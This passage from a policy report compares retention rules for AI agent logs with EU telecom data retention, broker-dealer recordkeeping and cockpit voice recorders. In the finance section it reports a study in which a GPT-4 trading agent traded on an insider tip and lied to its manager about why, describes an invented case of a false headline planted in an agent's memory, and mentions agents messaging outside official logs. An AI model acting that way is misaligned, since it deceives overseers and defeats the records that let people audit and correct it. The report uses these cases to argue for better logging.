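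Other American laws on AI records mostly cover developers' documents about their models rather than agents' logs. Under California's SB 53, a developer of the most advanced models that blacks out part of a published safety document must keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to keep records of their safety tests while the model was in use and for five years afterward, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes to bring it closer to California's law, so the current duty may differ from the June text.

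| Rule | Record | Who keeps it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Logs of high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | Appropriate to the purpose, at least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| California employment regulations | Data used in or produced by automated decisions | Employer | Four years from the record or the decision, whichever is later |
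| California SB 53 | Full versions of redacted safety documents | Developer of advanced models | Five years |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Safety tests and their results | Large developer | Time in use plus five years |

Long retention periods are easy to justify for test results and design files, which contain little about anyone's private life. The California employment rule is harder to justify because it requires keeping sensitive records for a long time. The regulations would be easier to defend if they also restricted who may open a file once the vacancy is closed.

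### What companies choose for themselves

Where no law sets a period, how long logs are kept often depends on a default setting in another company's software. Many companies send their agents' logs to a monitoring service. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy* describes one such service, which stores system prompts, messages, tool calls and tool results for thirty days by default. A customer can ask for as little as fourteen days or, by exception, up to a year in multiples of thirty days.

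An employer that used this service for a high-risk agent and kept the default period would break the six-month rule. Setting it to 180 days would not be quite enough, because six calendar months contain at least 181 days, so the employer would need 210. Lengthening the period does not restore logs that have already expired. In California the employer would also need a second archive, because the service's maximum period is three years too short.

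The service also applies one retention period to all the content of a run, so a company can't use it to keep the tool calls for a year and delete the conversations after a month, although that would often be best for privacy. The company would have to filter out the private text before sending the data, or store the list of actions somewhere else.

Grafana has chosen a different default for coding agents. Its ready-made integrations send only the model, the number of tokens, the tool names and the timing to the central log, while prompts, tool calls and results stay on the developer's machine. This keeps passwords out of the central log, and the *Soei* results suggest that agents' logs contain many of them. But after an accident, the company could see from the central log only that the agent had run a command. The other details would be available only if they were still on the developer's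 laptop.

The big AI companies designed their retention periods mainly for chats. The table gives the periods in their terms and help pages at the end of 2025, and some may have changed since.

| Company | Consumer chats | Developers' use through the API | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them; up to five years if the user allows training | 30 days | Two years for flagged text, seven years for safety scores |
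| OpenAI | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose three or 36 | 55 days | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read |
| Microsoft | 18 months | Up to 30 days | The customer sets the period for Microsoft 365 Copilot |

The periods for developers are the most relevant to agents, because companies usually build their agents on the API. These periods are all well short of six months, so a deployer with a high-risk agent can't rely on the model's supplier to have the log and must keep its own. The published periods also don't guarantee deletion. In the New York Times case, a court suspended OpenAI's thirty-day deletion period for ChatGPT users.

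When OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, in January 2025, it kept deleted conversations and screenshots for up to 90 days, three times as long as deleted ChatGPT conversations. The longer period is fair to argue for, since an agent can do damage on other people's websites that the owners may take weeks to notice. But a screenshot of somebody's bank account or inbox is also more revealing than most chats.

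Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also kept a copy of each session on the developer's computer, for thirty days by default. Changing the retention period on Anthropic's servers did not affect that copy.

Zero data retention also suits agents less well than chats. A company can process a single question and answer without storing them, but an agent often needs the company to store something between steps, such as an uploaded file, a saved conversation or a temporary workspace. OpenAI and Anthropic both excluded some features of this kind from their zero data retention contracts, and Anthropic also kept the results of its safety classifiers under these contracts. A hospital with such a contract should therefore check each feature its agent uses, because the contract may cover the patient's question but not the scan the agent uploaded with it.

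If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation as a breach of its rules, the company may keep the text for two years and the safety score for seven. The score can therefore exist for up to five years without the text it was based on. During that time, a nurse who had asked about a lethal dose in order to avoid one could no longer show that the classifier had misunderstood her, and nobody at Anthropic could check. If the company wants to use a score against someone, it should keep the text for as long as the score, or delete the score when it deletes the text.

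## The EU law that made telecom companies keep call records

The EU previously set a six-month minimum for keeping records in the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC), adopted in 2006. The directive made telephone and internet companies keep data about all their customers' communications for six months to two years, in case the police needed them. The EU's Court of Justice annulled it in 2014. While it was in force, several governments counted how old the records were when the police asked for them. These counts give a rough idea of how long after a record is made someone may ask for it. The Court's rulings help show how much data a government may order companies to store about people who have done nothing wrong.

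### What the companies had to keep

The directive covered landlines, mobile phones, internet access, email and internet telephony. If the patient in the appointment case had called her clinic from a mobile phone, her phone company would have had to keep both numbers, the subscribers' names and addresses, the time and length of the call, the identity of the handset, and the mast it was using when the call began. The directive did not allow companies to keep what she said, and it left out search queries because they also count as content. Even without the content, the record of a call to a cancer clinic reveals a good deal about the caller.

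Until then, companies generally had to erase such data once they no longer needed it to connect a call or bill for it. As customers moved to flat rates, companies stored less data, so the police had less to consult, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011). The bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005 made the matter seem urgent.

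The directive was meant to help the police investigate, detect and prosecute serious crime, but each country could decide what counted as serious. Eight countries also required companies to keep the data for wider purposes, such as all criminal offences or state security. Eleven required a judge to approve every request for data, while in two the police apparently only had to ask in writing. Ten countries chose a retention period of one year for everything, three chose six months, and Poland chose two years. Data protection authorities also found that some companies had kept more than the directive allowed, including website addresses and email headers.

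### How old the records were when police asked

Authorities across the EU made more than two million requests a year. The European Commission reports that around 70 per cent of the data they obtained in 2008 was at most three months old, and around 90 per cent at most six months old. It rounded these figures up from 67 and 86 per cent in a table covering nine countries. About two-thirds of the requests in that table came from the United Kingdom, so it mostly describes British practice. The last column below covers Poland's requests for 2009 and is calculated from the counts in the same report.

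| Age of the data | Landline | Mobile | Internet | All, nine countries | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 61% | 70% | 56% | 67% | 61% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28% | 18% | 19% | 19% | 17% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 11% | 18% | 12% | 12% |
| Over a year | 3% | 1% | 7% | 2% | 10% |

The nine-country figures seem to count only requests that companies could meet, which would leave out requests for data already deleted. The figures therefore may not show that six months is enough for six requests in seven. The discovery lags of Anthropic's incidents are truncated in the same way.

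Lithuania's statistics show how much demand for older data can be missed by counting only successful requests. The country had a six-month retention period and counted failed requests as well as successful ones. In 2009 its authorities made 6,770 requests for data more than six months old, and companies could meet only 196 of them. Of the 6,580 requests that failed that year, all but six were for data past the six-month limit. About one request in eleven was for older data, but an analyst who looked only at the successful requests would have concluded that almost nobody in Lithuania wanted it. The true demand was probably higher still, since officers often don't bother to request data they know are gone.

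In Poland, where companies kept data for two years, about 22 per cent of requests were for data older than six months. Requests for data 21 to 24 months old were more than twice as common as requests for data 18 to 21 months old. Officers may have hurried to get records before companies deleted them, or asked for everything a company had. Polish authorities could use the data for a wide range of purposes, so they may have made some of these requests because asking was easy, even when they had little need for the data.

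The age of the requested data also varied by type, with a quarter of the internet data older than six months, compared with about an eighth of the mobile data. The European Commission explains that investigators often start with telephone records, find a name, and only then look for the internet address that person was using. Late requests also came from investigations of organised crime and of financial fraud, which can take months to detect, and from slow legal procedures between countries. An investigation of an AI agent may well follow a similar path, from a complaint to a booking record, then to the agent's tool call, and finally to the email that misled the agent. The email would then be the oldest record requested and also the most private.

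### Whether crimes went unsolved

On 2 March 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court annulled the German law that implemented the directive. The court considered keeping the data for six months to be at the upper limit of what could be proportionate, and it worried that people who felt watched would use their rights less freely. After the ruling, German companies no longer had to keep the data, so researchers could study what happened to police work without it.

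The Federal Office of Justice commissioned a study from the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law. *Schutzlücken durch Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (roughly, "gaps in protection caused by the end of data retention"; Albrecht, Brunst and colleagues, 2011) mainly examined whether there was a fall in clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that the police consider solved. The researchers followed these rates over many years for different kinds of crime. They also interviewed police officers, prosecutors and judges, reanalysed earlier data on requests, and made some comparisons with Austria, which had no retention duty, and Switzerland, which had had one for about ten years.

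They could not connect any change in clearance rates with the loss of the data, even for the crimes where police said they needed the data most. Albrecht (2012), in *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung*, a summary for a parliamentary hearing, adds that Switzerland did no better against internet fraud or swindlers who phone old people pretending to be their grandchildren.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. There was no control group, and Albrecht concedes that only a drastic fall in clearance rates would have been visible. Suppose police solve 55 per cent of crimes, and old call data are decisive in one solved case in 200 (both figures are invented). Losing the data would lower the rate to about 54.7 per cent, a drop too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The police had also adapted. Officers reported asking for data sooner and more often, and tapping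 more telephones, which is more intrusive. If wiretaps made up for the missing records, the clearance rate would stay the same, but people might have less privacy.

The officers interviewed, from every kind of police department, considered historical call data indispensable, and practitioners generally wanted it kept for six months. The European Commission cites a German case in which someone murdered a police officer, fled in the victim's vehicle, abandoned it, and phoned to arrange other transport. There were no witnesses and no forensic evidence, so investigators had to start from the call. The Commission also reports that the lack of retention laws in some countries hindered an operation against an international network of child abusers, in which the internet addresses could be up to a year old. A statement to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, argues from serious cases that call data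 can clear a suspect as well as convict one, but it is not presented as an empirical study.

Albrecht is sceptical of such examples. For a case to show that a missing record mattered, the data must have existed, they must have produced a lead, and someone must have been able to connect them to a particular person. It also helps if the case resembles others. The researchers checked five killings in Germany from a list that the Federal Criminal Police Office compiled to show the need for retention. Three led to convictions for murder or manslaughter within a year. In the fourth, retained data were available when the investigation began but could not have solved the case. The researchers could not trace the outcome of the fifth.

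*Der Spiegel* suggested in 2012 that the study had been written to suit the government, which the Max-Planck-Institut (2012) denied. The study and the police could both be right. A few serious cases may depend on old records without changing the national average, and a list of such cases does not show how many there are.

Later research has not settled the matter. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, describe what they call a first academic study of the effect on crime, which covers 11 EU countries from 2000 to 2019. It found that crime fell after countries introduced retention, but only after at least a year. The apparent reason was that people felt watched, not that more of them went to prison. If so, crime fell because of the same reaction that seems to have driven readers away from Wikipedia's articles on terrorism, and a government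 can't easily reduce crime this way without also discouraging lawful reading.

### Why the Court annulled the directive

In *Digital Rights Ireland*, decided on 8 April 2014, the Court of Justice accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that call data could help. But it annulled the directive for interfering with privacy more than was strictly necessary. The court was applying a proportionality test, which asks whether a measure serves its aim and whether a less intrusive one would be enough.

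The directive covered practically everyone in Europe who used a phone or the internet. Companies had to keep a person's data even if nothing linked that person, even remotely, to a serious crime. The directive made no exception for people bound by professional confidentiality, such as lawyers.

The directive also left the rules on access to national law. It set no objective limit on which officials could see the data or for which crimes, and it did not require a court or an independent body to approve requests beforehand. It did not ensure that companies protected the data well enough or kept it inside the EU.

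The Court's objection to the retention period is the most useful one for agent logs. The directive allowed anything from six to 24 months, without distinguishing between kinds of data by how useful they might be. Some countries had made their own distinctions, but not obviously by usefulness. Ireland, Italy, Malta, Slovakia and Slovenia all kept internet data for less time than telephone data, although the police tended to ask for internet data later. Those countries may have thought internet data more private. That would be a good reason to keep it for less time, but a legislator has to weigh privacy against usefulness.

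### From targeted retention to separate storage

Several governments kept their national laws after the annulment. In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the Court held that national laws could not require general retention of everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime. Countries could order targeted retention to fight serious crime, limited for instance to certain people or places, but a court or independent body normally had to approve access to the data first. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to national security. It also let countries order companies to preserve data they already have when there is a reason to, much like a legal hold.

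A short retention period did not solve the problem. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court also rejected a new German law that required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and most other traffic data for only ten. It did so because the law still covered nearly everyone, and because even a few weeks of such data can reveal where people live, where they go and whom they know.

Targeting has been hard to put into practice. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, considers the "targeted" laws in Belgium and Denmark to be general retention in disguise. France has relied on the exception for national security, and its prosecutors have affirmed a threat continuously since 1994, so an exception meant for emergencies has become routine. Governments complain that nobody knows beforehand whose records the police will need. Many would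 prefer to keep a broad set of data, vary the retention period by category and control access strictly. The Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, replies that good rules on access cannot make up for storing too much.

In April 2024, the Court moved closer to the governments' position in a case about Hadopi, a French agency that sent warnings to people suspected of sharing copyrighted works online. The Court allowed general retention of internet protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that identify a connection, to find people suspected of ordinary offences. As a condition, companies must keep the addresses in "watertight" separation from other data, so that no one can combine the two into a picture of a person's private life. The agency can then learn who was using an address at a certain moment, but not what else that person did online.

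Some lawyers regard the ruling as a change of direction, while others think it applies only to cases like Hadopi's. On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, proposed extending it to all traffic and location data, again on strict conditions (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). The Belgian law before him would still fail under his proposal, because it does not require real separation and in some circumstances lets companies decide which data they need and extend the retention period themselves. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

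The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, had already taken the opposite view. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports the Board's position that the Hadopi reasoning cannot justify wider retention of traffic and location data. The regulators seem to have the better argument about location. An IP address alone reveals little about someone's life, but a month of location data, even with no name attached, is usually enough to find where the person lives and works.

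The European Commission has been considering a new data retention law. It planned to finish assessing the options in early 2026 and, if the result was favourable, to propose a law by the middle of the year. By July it had published neither the assessment nor a proposal, and at least one influential government had reservations. It seems to have proposed nothing since. The German cabinet has adopted a bill that would make internet providers keep IP addresses for three months. Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework* reports that some governments want any EU retention period to be a minimum, so that they can keep their own longer ones.

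### Applying the Court's tests to agents

The Court's tests in these rulings apply to governments that order companies to keep data, so they do not directly limit an insurer that decides to log its own agent. That insurer still has to satisfy the GDPR. The tests would apply to a law like the AI Act, whose six-month minimum looks fairly safe because it covers only high-risk systems and does not give the police a general right to the logs. The minimum would look less safe if most general-purpose agents came to count as high-risk and people used them for everything.

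The records also differ in whose actions they describe. A phone company is usually a bystander to its customers' calls, and the directive made it keep records of those calls in case they incriminated someone. An insurer's log describes what the insurer's own product did, and is most likely to incriminate the insurer. The patient and her brother may want the log kept, though few people would want that for their phone records, and the insurer may be tempted to delete too much. An independent check on access is enough for phone records that a company has no wish to hide, but agent logs also need a check on deletion.

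The Court thought that the directive left the core of the right to privacy intact, partly because companies did not keep the content of communications. An agent's transcript is almost entirely content, so a law that ordered companies to keep every agent's full transcripts would interfere with privacy more than the directive did. The Court annulled the directive, and it would probably reject such a law too.

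Targeted retention makes more sense for agents if it depends on what the agent did rather than on who was using it. Nobody can predict which patient's run will go wrong, just as the police cannot predict whose calls they will need. But the insurer can tell which log entries record a cancellation, a payment or a message to an outsider, and keep those longer than entries for searches that changed nothing.

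A list of actions can still reveal a lot about a patient's private life if it shows, for example, a clinic one week and a divorce lawyer the next. Based on the Hadopi condition, the insurer could file each action under a random number and keep the key that links numbers to patients in a separate system with different staff. When the brother complains, he brings the clinic's booking reference, which leads to one entry, and the insurer needs the key only for that entry. Each action needs its own number, because a single number for all of a patient's actions would let anyone reading the log connect them. The entries must also contain little detail, because anyone who reads the text of an email, for example, may recognise the patient without the key.

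Szpunar's complaint about the Belgian law also applies to many privacy policies. A company that promises to keep logs "as long as necessary" is still free to choose which data it keeps and to extend the period. It should state a period for each kind of entry, who can extend it, and on what grounds.

To check whether those periods are right, the company should record every request for a log entry, the date of the logged action, and whether the entry still existed, much as Lithuania's authorities did.

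## Broker-dealer records and cockpit voice recorders

American broker-dealers and airlines have recorded their staff's conversations for decades, long enough to find out where their rules for doing so fail. The two sets of rules are nearly opposite. Broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep almost every business message for at least three years, and regulators can demand any of them. An airliner's cockpit voice recorder keeps only the most recent hours of sound, and the law allows few people to hear it.

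### What brokers keep

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, dates from 1948. Its current text, published in the eCFR as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets a different minimum retention period for each kind of record.

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily record of all trades, and other core accounts | Six years |
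| Business messages sent and received, including internal ones | Three years |
| Terms on which a customer opened and held an account | Six years after the account closes |
| Compliance manuals | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports that check accounts for unusual activity | 18 months |
| Charters and minute books | Life of the firm and of any successor |

Firms must keep the records in the first two rows in an easily accessible place for the first two years. This requirement mattered more when records were on paper, because firms with electronic storage must now be ready to produce a record of any age immediately.

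The rule requires firms to keep messages only half as long as accounts, even though the messages are more revealing. It sets no maximum, so a firm that never deletes anything complies.

Several retention periods start when something ends, rather than when somebody writes the record. An examiner who finds a bad trade needs the manual that applied on the day of the trade, even if it was already ten years old. An agent's system prompt serves much the same purpose as a manual, so its retention period should start when the company replaces it. If the period started when an engineer wrote the prompt, the company could erase instructions that its agent was still following.

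### Storage that can restore the original

A firm can store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase. Since January 2023 it has also been allowed to use an ordinary system with an audit trail. The trail must record every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and the firm must be able to re-create the original record from it.

Suppose a broker emails a customer in March that a fund "cannot lose money", and in June tries to change the stored copy to "has rarely lost money". The first kind of storage would prevent the change, while the second would allow it but let an examiner see the change and read the March wording. The hash chain described earlier is weaker than the second kind because it would reveal the change but could not restore the text.

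It is also worse for privacy. If a customer sends the broker a medical letter by mistake, the firm cannot permanently delete it until the retention period ends, because the system must be able to restore it. An insurer with such a system could not erase the brother's biopsy email on request. This kind of storage suits lists of trades or actions much better than transcripts full of other people's correspondence.

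The rule also requires a senior executive or an outside party to promise regulators in writing to supply the records if the firm doesn't. An outside company that stores the records must also give a written undertaking, and a firm that leaves the business must keep its records for the rest of the required retention period. Character.AI's chats had no such protection when they became part of a bankruptcy sale.

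The SEC, state regulators and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, can all demand a broker's records without a complaint or a court order. Police in the EU normally cannot get phone records so easily. But examiners read a broker's messages mostly to check on the broker, and if they needed permission first, a dishonest firm would have more time to prepare.

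### Messages outside the archive

In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep business messages that employees had sent by WhatsApp, text and personal email. Employees, including managers who were supposed to prevent the practice, sent such messages from at least January 2018 to November 2020. In September 2022, 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion for similar failures. By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties.

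The SEC penalised the firms for the missing records and did not have to prove that the messages hid a fraud. That is probably the only workable approach, since a regulator can seldom show what a lost message contained. The missing records still harmed other investigations. While the practice continued, JPMorgan answered SEC demands for documents in those investigations, often without searching employees' phones. Its archive may have seemed complete to investigators, who could not tell what was missing.

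The total does not show how much evasion continued after the first fines, because many later cases concerned old conduct. Two SEC commissioners argued in 2024 that firms were still failing despite heavy compliance spending and that the SEC should reconsider its approach. The agency has since put possible changes to broker-dealer recordkeeping on its agenda, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*.

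Agents create the same problem in two ways. A broker who knows that the firm logs its approved assistant can ask a chatbot on his own phone instead. Agents can also exchange messages outside the official log, as OpenAI's agents apparently did on a German website. Keeping the log longer would not preserve those messages.

A company cannot monitor a broker's private phone, but it can log all of an agent's traffic by routing it through one gateway, provided the agent cannot bypass it.

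### Whether a prompt is a business record

Rule 17a-4 predates generative AI, and as of July 2026 neither the SEC nor FINRA had said whether a prompt or its output counts as a record, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026). Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, find compelling arguments on both sides. A prompt may be just a command to software, or it may work like an internal memo, which firms have to keep. Duane Morris also cites a June KPMG survey in which 51 per cent of banks were already piloting agents.

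FINRA's oversight report for 2026 was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents (Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). Some commentators concluded from the report that firms must keep their prompts. Archive Intel traces this conclusion to a single sentence, in which FINRA suggests that firms monitoring their AI tools might store logs of prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting", and says that this is not a recordkeeping requirement. Archive Intel's reading is more credible because the company sells archiving software and would gain from a stricter one. FINRA's report for 2027, published in December 2026, again covers agents and urges firms to tighten their controls on AI (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026).

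The law firm Shumaker advises firms to treat these logs as records when they use them in supervision, recommendations or dealings with customers (*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*). This seems the right test, because it depends on what the prompt was for. If a broker asks an assistant for a reason to recommend a risky fund to a cautious customer, the prompt may be the best evidence of why the customer lost money, while nobody will need a prompt for a birthday greeting three years later. The test is harder to apply, because somebody has to read the prompts to sort them. Diamond and Sheridan suggest that cautious firms consider restricting staff to approved tools that save everything.

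Reasoning traces are a harder case. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, concludes that neither Rule 17a-4 nor the EU's AI Act settles whether prompts, retrieved material, reasoning and changes to an agent's memory are records. It ranks evidence as an auditor would, with confirmation from an exchange or a broker first, then internal records such as tool-call logs, and the agent's own account last.

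They have good reason to put the agent's account last. In one experiment they review, GPT-4 acted as a trading agent, received an insider tip, traded on it in most runs and usually gave its manager a false reason. An auditor who relied on the agent's report would have accepted the lie. The researchers could detect the lie only by comparing what the agent wrote with what it did, so even untrustworthy text may be worth keeping with the trade order.

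Ren and colleagues also use an invented example to show what an order record leaves out. On Day 1, someone plants a false headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA in an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that the company's prospects are good. It orders 2,000 shares on Day 3 and 1,000 on Day 5, and a loss on Day 9 prompts a review. The order records show the two purchases, but only the log of the agent's memory shows that both came from the false headline and that a bond trade on Day 4 did not. The broker's statement shows that the agent has bought 2,800 shares, not the 3,000 in its own books.

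With an ordinary trading program, a firm could often find out why it placed an order by rerunning the old version on the old data. This is less reliable with agents. In tests covered by the survey, the most advanced models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50 to 96 per cent of the time. Some small models repeated theirs almost every time, but were only 20 to 42 per cent accurate. A firm that discards an agent's working may therefore be unable to reconstruct it.

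The survey lists five things as necessary to reconstruct a decision: the inputs with their times, the reasoning, the link between the order and its purpose, the model version, and any human approval. The studies it covers recorded at most three. It recommends that firms include agent traces in the policies that already govern their books. For an agent's memory, the rule for manuals would be a better model than the rule for messages, because an entry stored in January may cause a trade in December. The retention period should not start until the agent has stopped using the entry.

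### The two-hour loop

A cockpit voice recorder records the pilots' conversation, their radio calls, and sounds such as alarms, engines and switches. It starts when the aircraft powers up. The first recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes. The US later required at least two hours. When the recorder is full, it writes over the oldest sound.

The loop works well in a crash because the power fails, the recorder stops, and the last two hours survive. After a less serious event, the aircraft may fly on or wait at a gate with its power on, and the recorder overwrites the recording within two hours unless someone switches the recorder off. Investigators are therefore most likely to lose recordings of near misses, which they could learn from before a fatal accident happens.

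In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time Air Canada's officials learned how serious this was, the cockpit voice recording was gone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, still found several serious safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots had made their decisions. Other records could show what had happened better than why it had happened, as is also the case with agents.

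The new rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lists 17 events from 2002 to 2018 in which relevant sound was lost (*25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production*, 2026). The NTSB counted at least 14 more between 2018 and January 2024. One of the best-known losses followed that month's Alaska Airlines accident, in which a panel blew out of the side of the aircraft. In July 2026 the FAA advised crews and mechanics to cut the recorder's power after any reportable event, and advised airlines to put this in their manuals (Godlewski, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*, 2026).

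Like the Air Canada jet, an agent usually carries on working after a harmful mistake. If its log has a fixed size, new entries overwrite old ones, and the busiest agents lose their evidence soonest. A company can avoid this by setting the retention period in days rather than gigabytes. It can also have the software copy a run's log to safe storage as soon as someone complains, instead of relying on an employee to remember.

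### Twenty-five hours

Congress ordered longer cockpit voice recordings in May 2024, and the FAA issued its own, broader rule on 2 February 2026. The dates below come from the FAA's August 2026 notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. The two middle rows apply only to aircraft that already had to carry a voice recorder.

| Aircraft | When a 25-hour recorder is compulsory |
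|---|---|
| New aircraft in airline service, or transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with up to 29 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other new aircraft under 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |

The first two deadlines apply to new aircraft and the last to existing ones, so for several years some aircraft will still have the older recorders and investigators will continue to lose recordings. The act of Congress itself sets the deadline for existing airliners, so the FAA can enforce it without writing another rule. Europe has required 25 hours of recording on large new aircraft since 2021.

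Even 25 hours is short compared with the time it takes to discover agent incidents. The list of lost recordings includes two delays in notifying investigators: 46 hours for San Francisco, and four days for an aircraft that lost pitch control while taking off from Austin in 2013. If an airliner is powered on for twelve hours a day (an invented figure), a 25-hour loop covers about two days. That might just have saved the San Francisco recording, but not the Austin one.

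Storage cost was a minor obstacle for new aircraft. The FAA puts the extra price of a 25-hour recorder at no more than $5,209, and the rule's total cost at no more than $69.7 million over 20 years. At the value the agency usually assigns to a life, preventing five deaths in that time would cover the cost. The agency could not estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent.

Privacy was a bigger objection, raised in 37 of the 114 submissions on the proposal. Five pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association and the Teamsters, feared that people would misuse or leak the longer recordings. The Teamsters and several individuals warned that pilots would speak less freely if they expected their employer to misread a remark. That is also a safety problem, because pilots catch each other's mistakes by talking. Other commenters pointed out that a recorder would now hold audio from earlier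 flights unrelated to the event. That audio may include crews who had already gone home and had no part in the event.

The FAA replied that it may not use a recording, whatever its length, to fine a pilot or act against a licence, and that nobody had reported any misuse by the agency. It judged that the safety benefit outweighed the privacy risk. But it conceded that it can't control what an airline does with a recorder once the agency has returned it, and told pilots to raise that with the airlines. The reply therefore mostly covers the FAA's own conduct, although much of the pilots' concern was about their employers.

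No one knows whether pilots will talk less. Researchers could look for an answer in Europe, where crews have flown with the longer recorders for several years.

### Who may hear the recording

Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB may not release a cockpit recording to the public. It must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. The public can then learn that a pilot misread an instruction without hearing his unrelated private conversations.

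Another section of the U.S. Code limits the recording's use in court. A party to a case can obtain it only after the judge has reviewed it privately and decided that the available transcript is not enough for a fair trial and the recording is needed for one. The judge must then restrict its use to that case and to people who need it. If it becomes evidence, it stays under seal. Litigants also can't use the NTSB's report on the accident in a civil suit for damages, which separates the board's search for causes from disputes over who should pay.

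This test is stricter than the one in the ChatGPT case, where no judge could have read all 20 million conversations first. A private review of one agent run, however, would be practical.

The NTSB keeps cockpit recordings secret, but it had published images of the sound spectrum from some of them, including one from the crash of a UPS cargo aircraft in Louisville in 2025. In 2026 people used these images to reconstruct approximations of the audio, and the board temporarily closed its whole public archive of investigation files, according to the NTSB's *Docket Status*. One of them told NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) that somebody could probably have written the code for this by hand, but much more slowly. A company that seals an agent's transcript should therefore also seal anything from which someone could reconstruct it, such as a detailed summary.

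Limits on how information can be used can also encourage people to share what they could have withheld. In October 2026 the FAA protected certain safety information that industry groups share with it, to encourage voluntary reports (Ryan 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). AI companies similarly decide how much to tell outsiders about an incident.

### Many firms and no single regulator

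The FAA could defend recordings twelve times as long partly because the limits on their use stayed the same. Its investigators obtain recorder data in about 75 cases a year, from a fleet of about 28,000 aircraft, so hardly anyone will hear most of the extra hours. Strict limits make longer recordings easier to accept, but the pilots' objections show that the limits must also apply to the company that owns the recorder.

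Brokers' messages have far weaker limits on use than cockpit recordings, and the main reason to keep them for so long is that examiners can read them without warning. If nobody could inspect the archive, a firm could discard embarrassing messages unnoticed and keep the helpful ones. Even with examiners, the violations in the WhatsApp cases went on for years.

Agents are hard to fit into the brokers' system because one agent may work for hundreds of companies. Suppose 300 insurers use the same appointment agent, each for 10,000 bookings a year, and the agent cancels the wrong person's appointment once in 20,000 bookings. The average insurer would see one error every two years and might blame the patient. All 300 together would see 150 a year. An examiner who visited one insurer would miss the pattern, and the provider might miss it too if its contracts require zero data retention.

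The same problem exists in finance, where supervision is strongest. Ren and colleagues point out that no single firm's records can show whether trading agents are copying one another, colluding or failing together. They found no supervisory text that prescribes a record format for agents, so an examiner with access to several firms might struggle to compare their logs. In April 2026, US bank regulators also left agents out of their new guidance on managing model risk.

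Outside finance, the insurer, the clinic and the booking service may each answer to a different authority, and the agent's provider may answer to none that can demand its logs. In that case, requiring every company to keep full transcripts for three years would create archives like the brokers', but without comparable examiners to inspect them. But FINRA can already inspect brokerages, so it is reasonable to make those that use agents keep the prompts behind their recommendations for as long as their other business messages.

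The cockpit system depends on somebody noticing the accident quickly and on one body having the authority to investigate. Neither condition holds for most AI agents. The limits on how recordings may be used are more worth copying than the length of the recording, and the access rules proposed later for agent logs start from those limits.

The limits would need one change for agent logs. A person harmed by an agent should be able to get the record of the action that affected him without first persuading a judge that he needs it for a fair trial. The limits protect pilots, who are employees, from having their own words used against them. An insurer that could invoke the same limits might use them to keep the brother from learning that its agent had cancelled his appointment.

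## Sealing and expunging criminal records

Unlike cockpit recordings, which the law closes to nearly everyone from the start, most American criminal records are open while they are new. A state may seal or expunge them years later, after employers and landlords have had plenty of time to read them. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have measured whether this delayed closing helps people with records. For most of these people, it seems to come too late to lead to a better job.

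### What it means to clear a record

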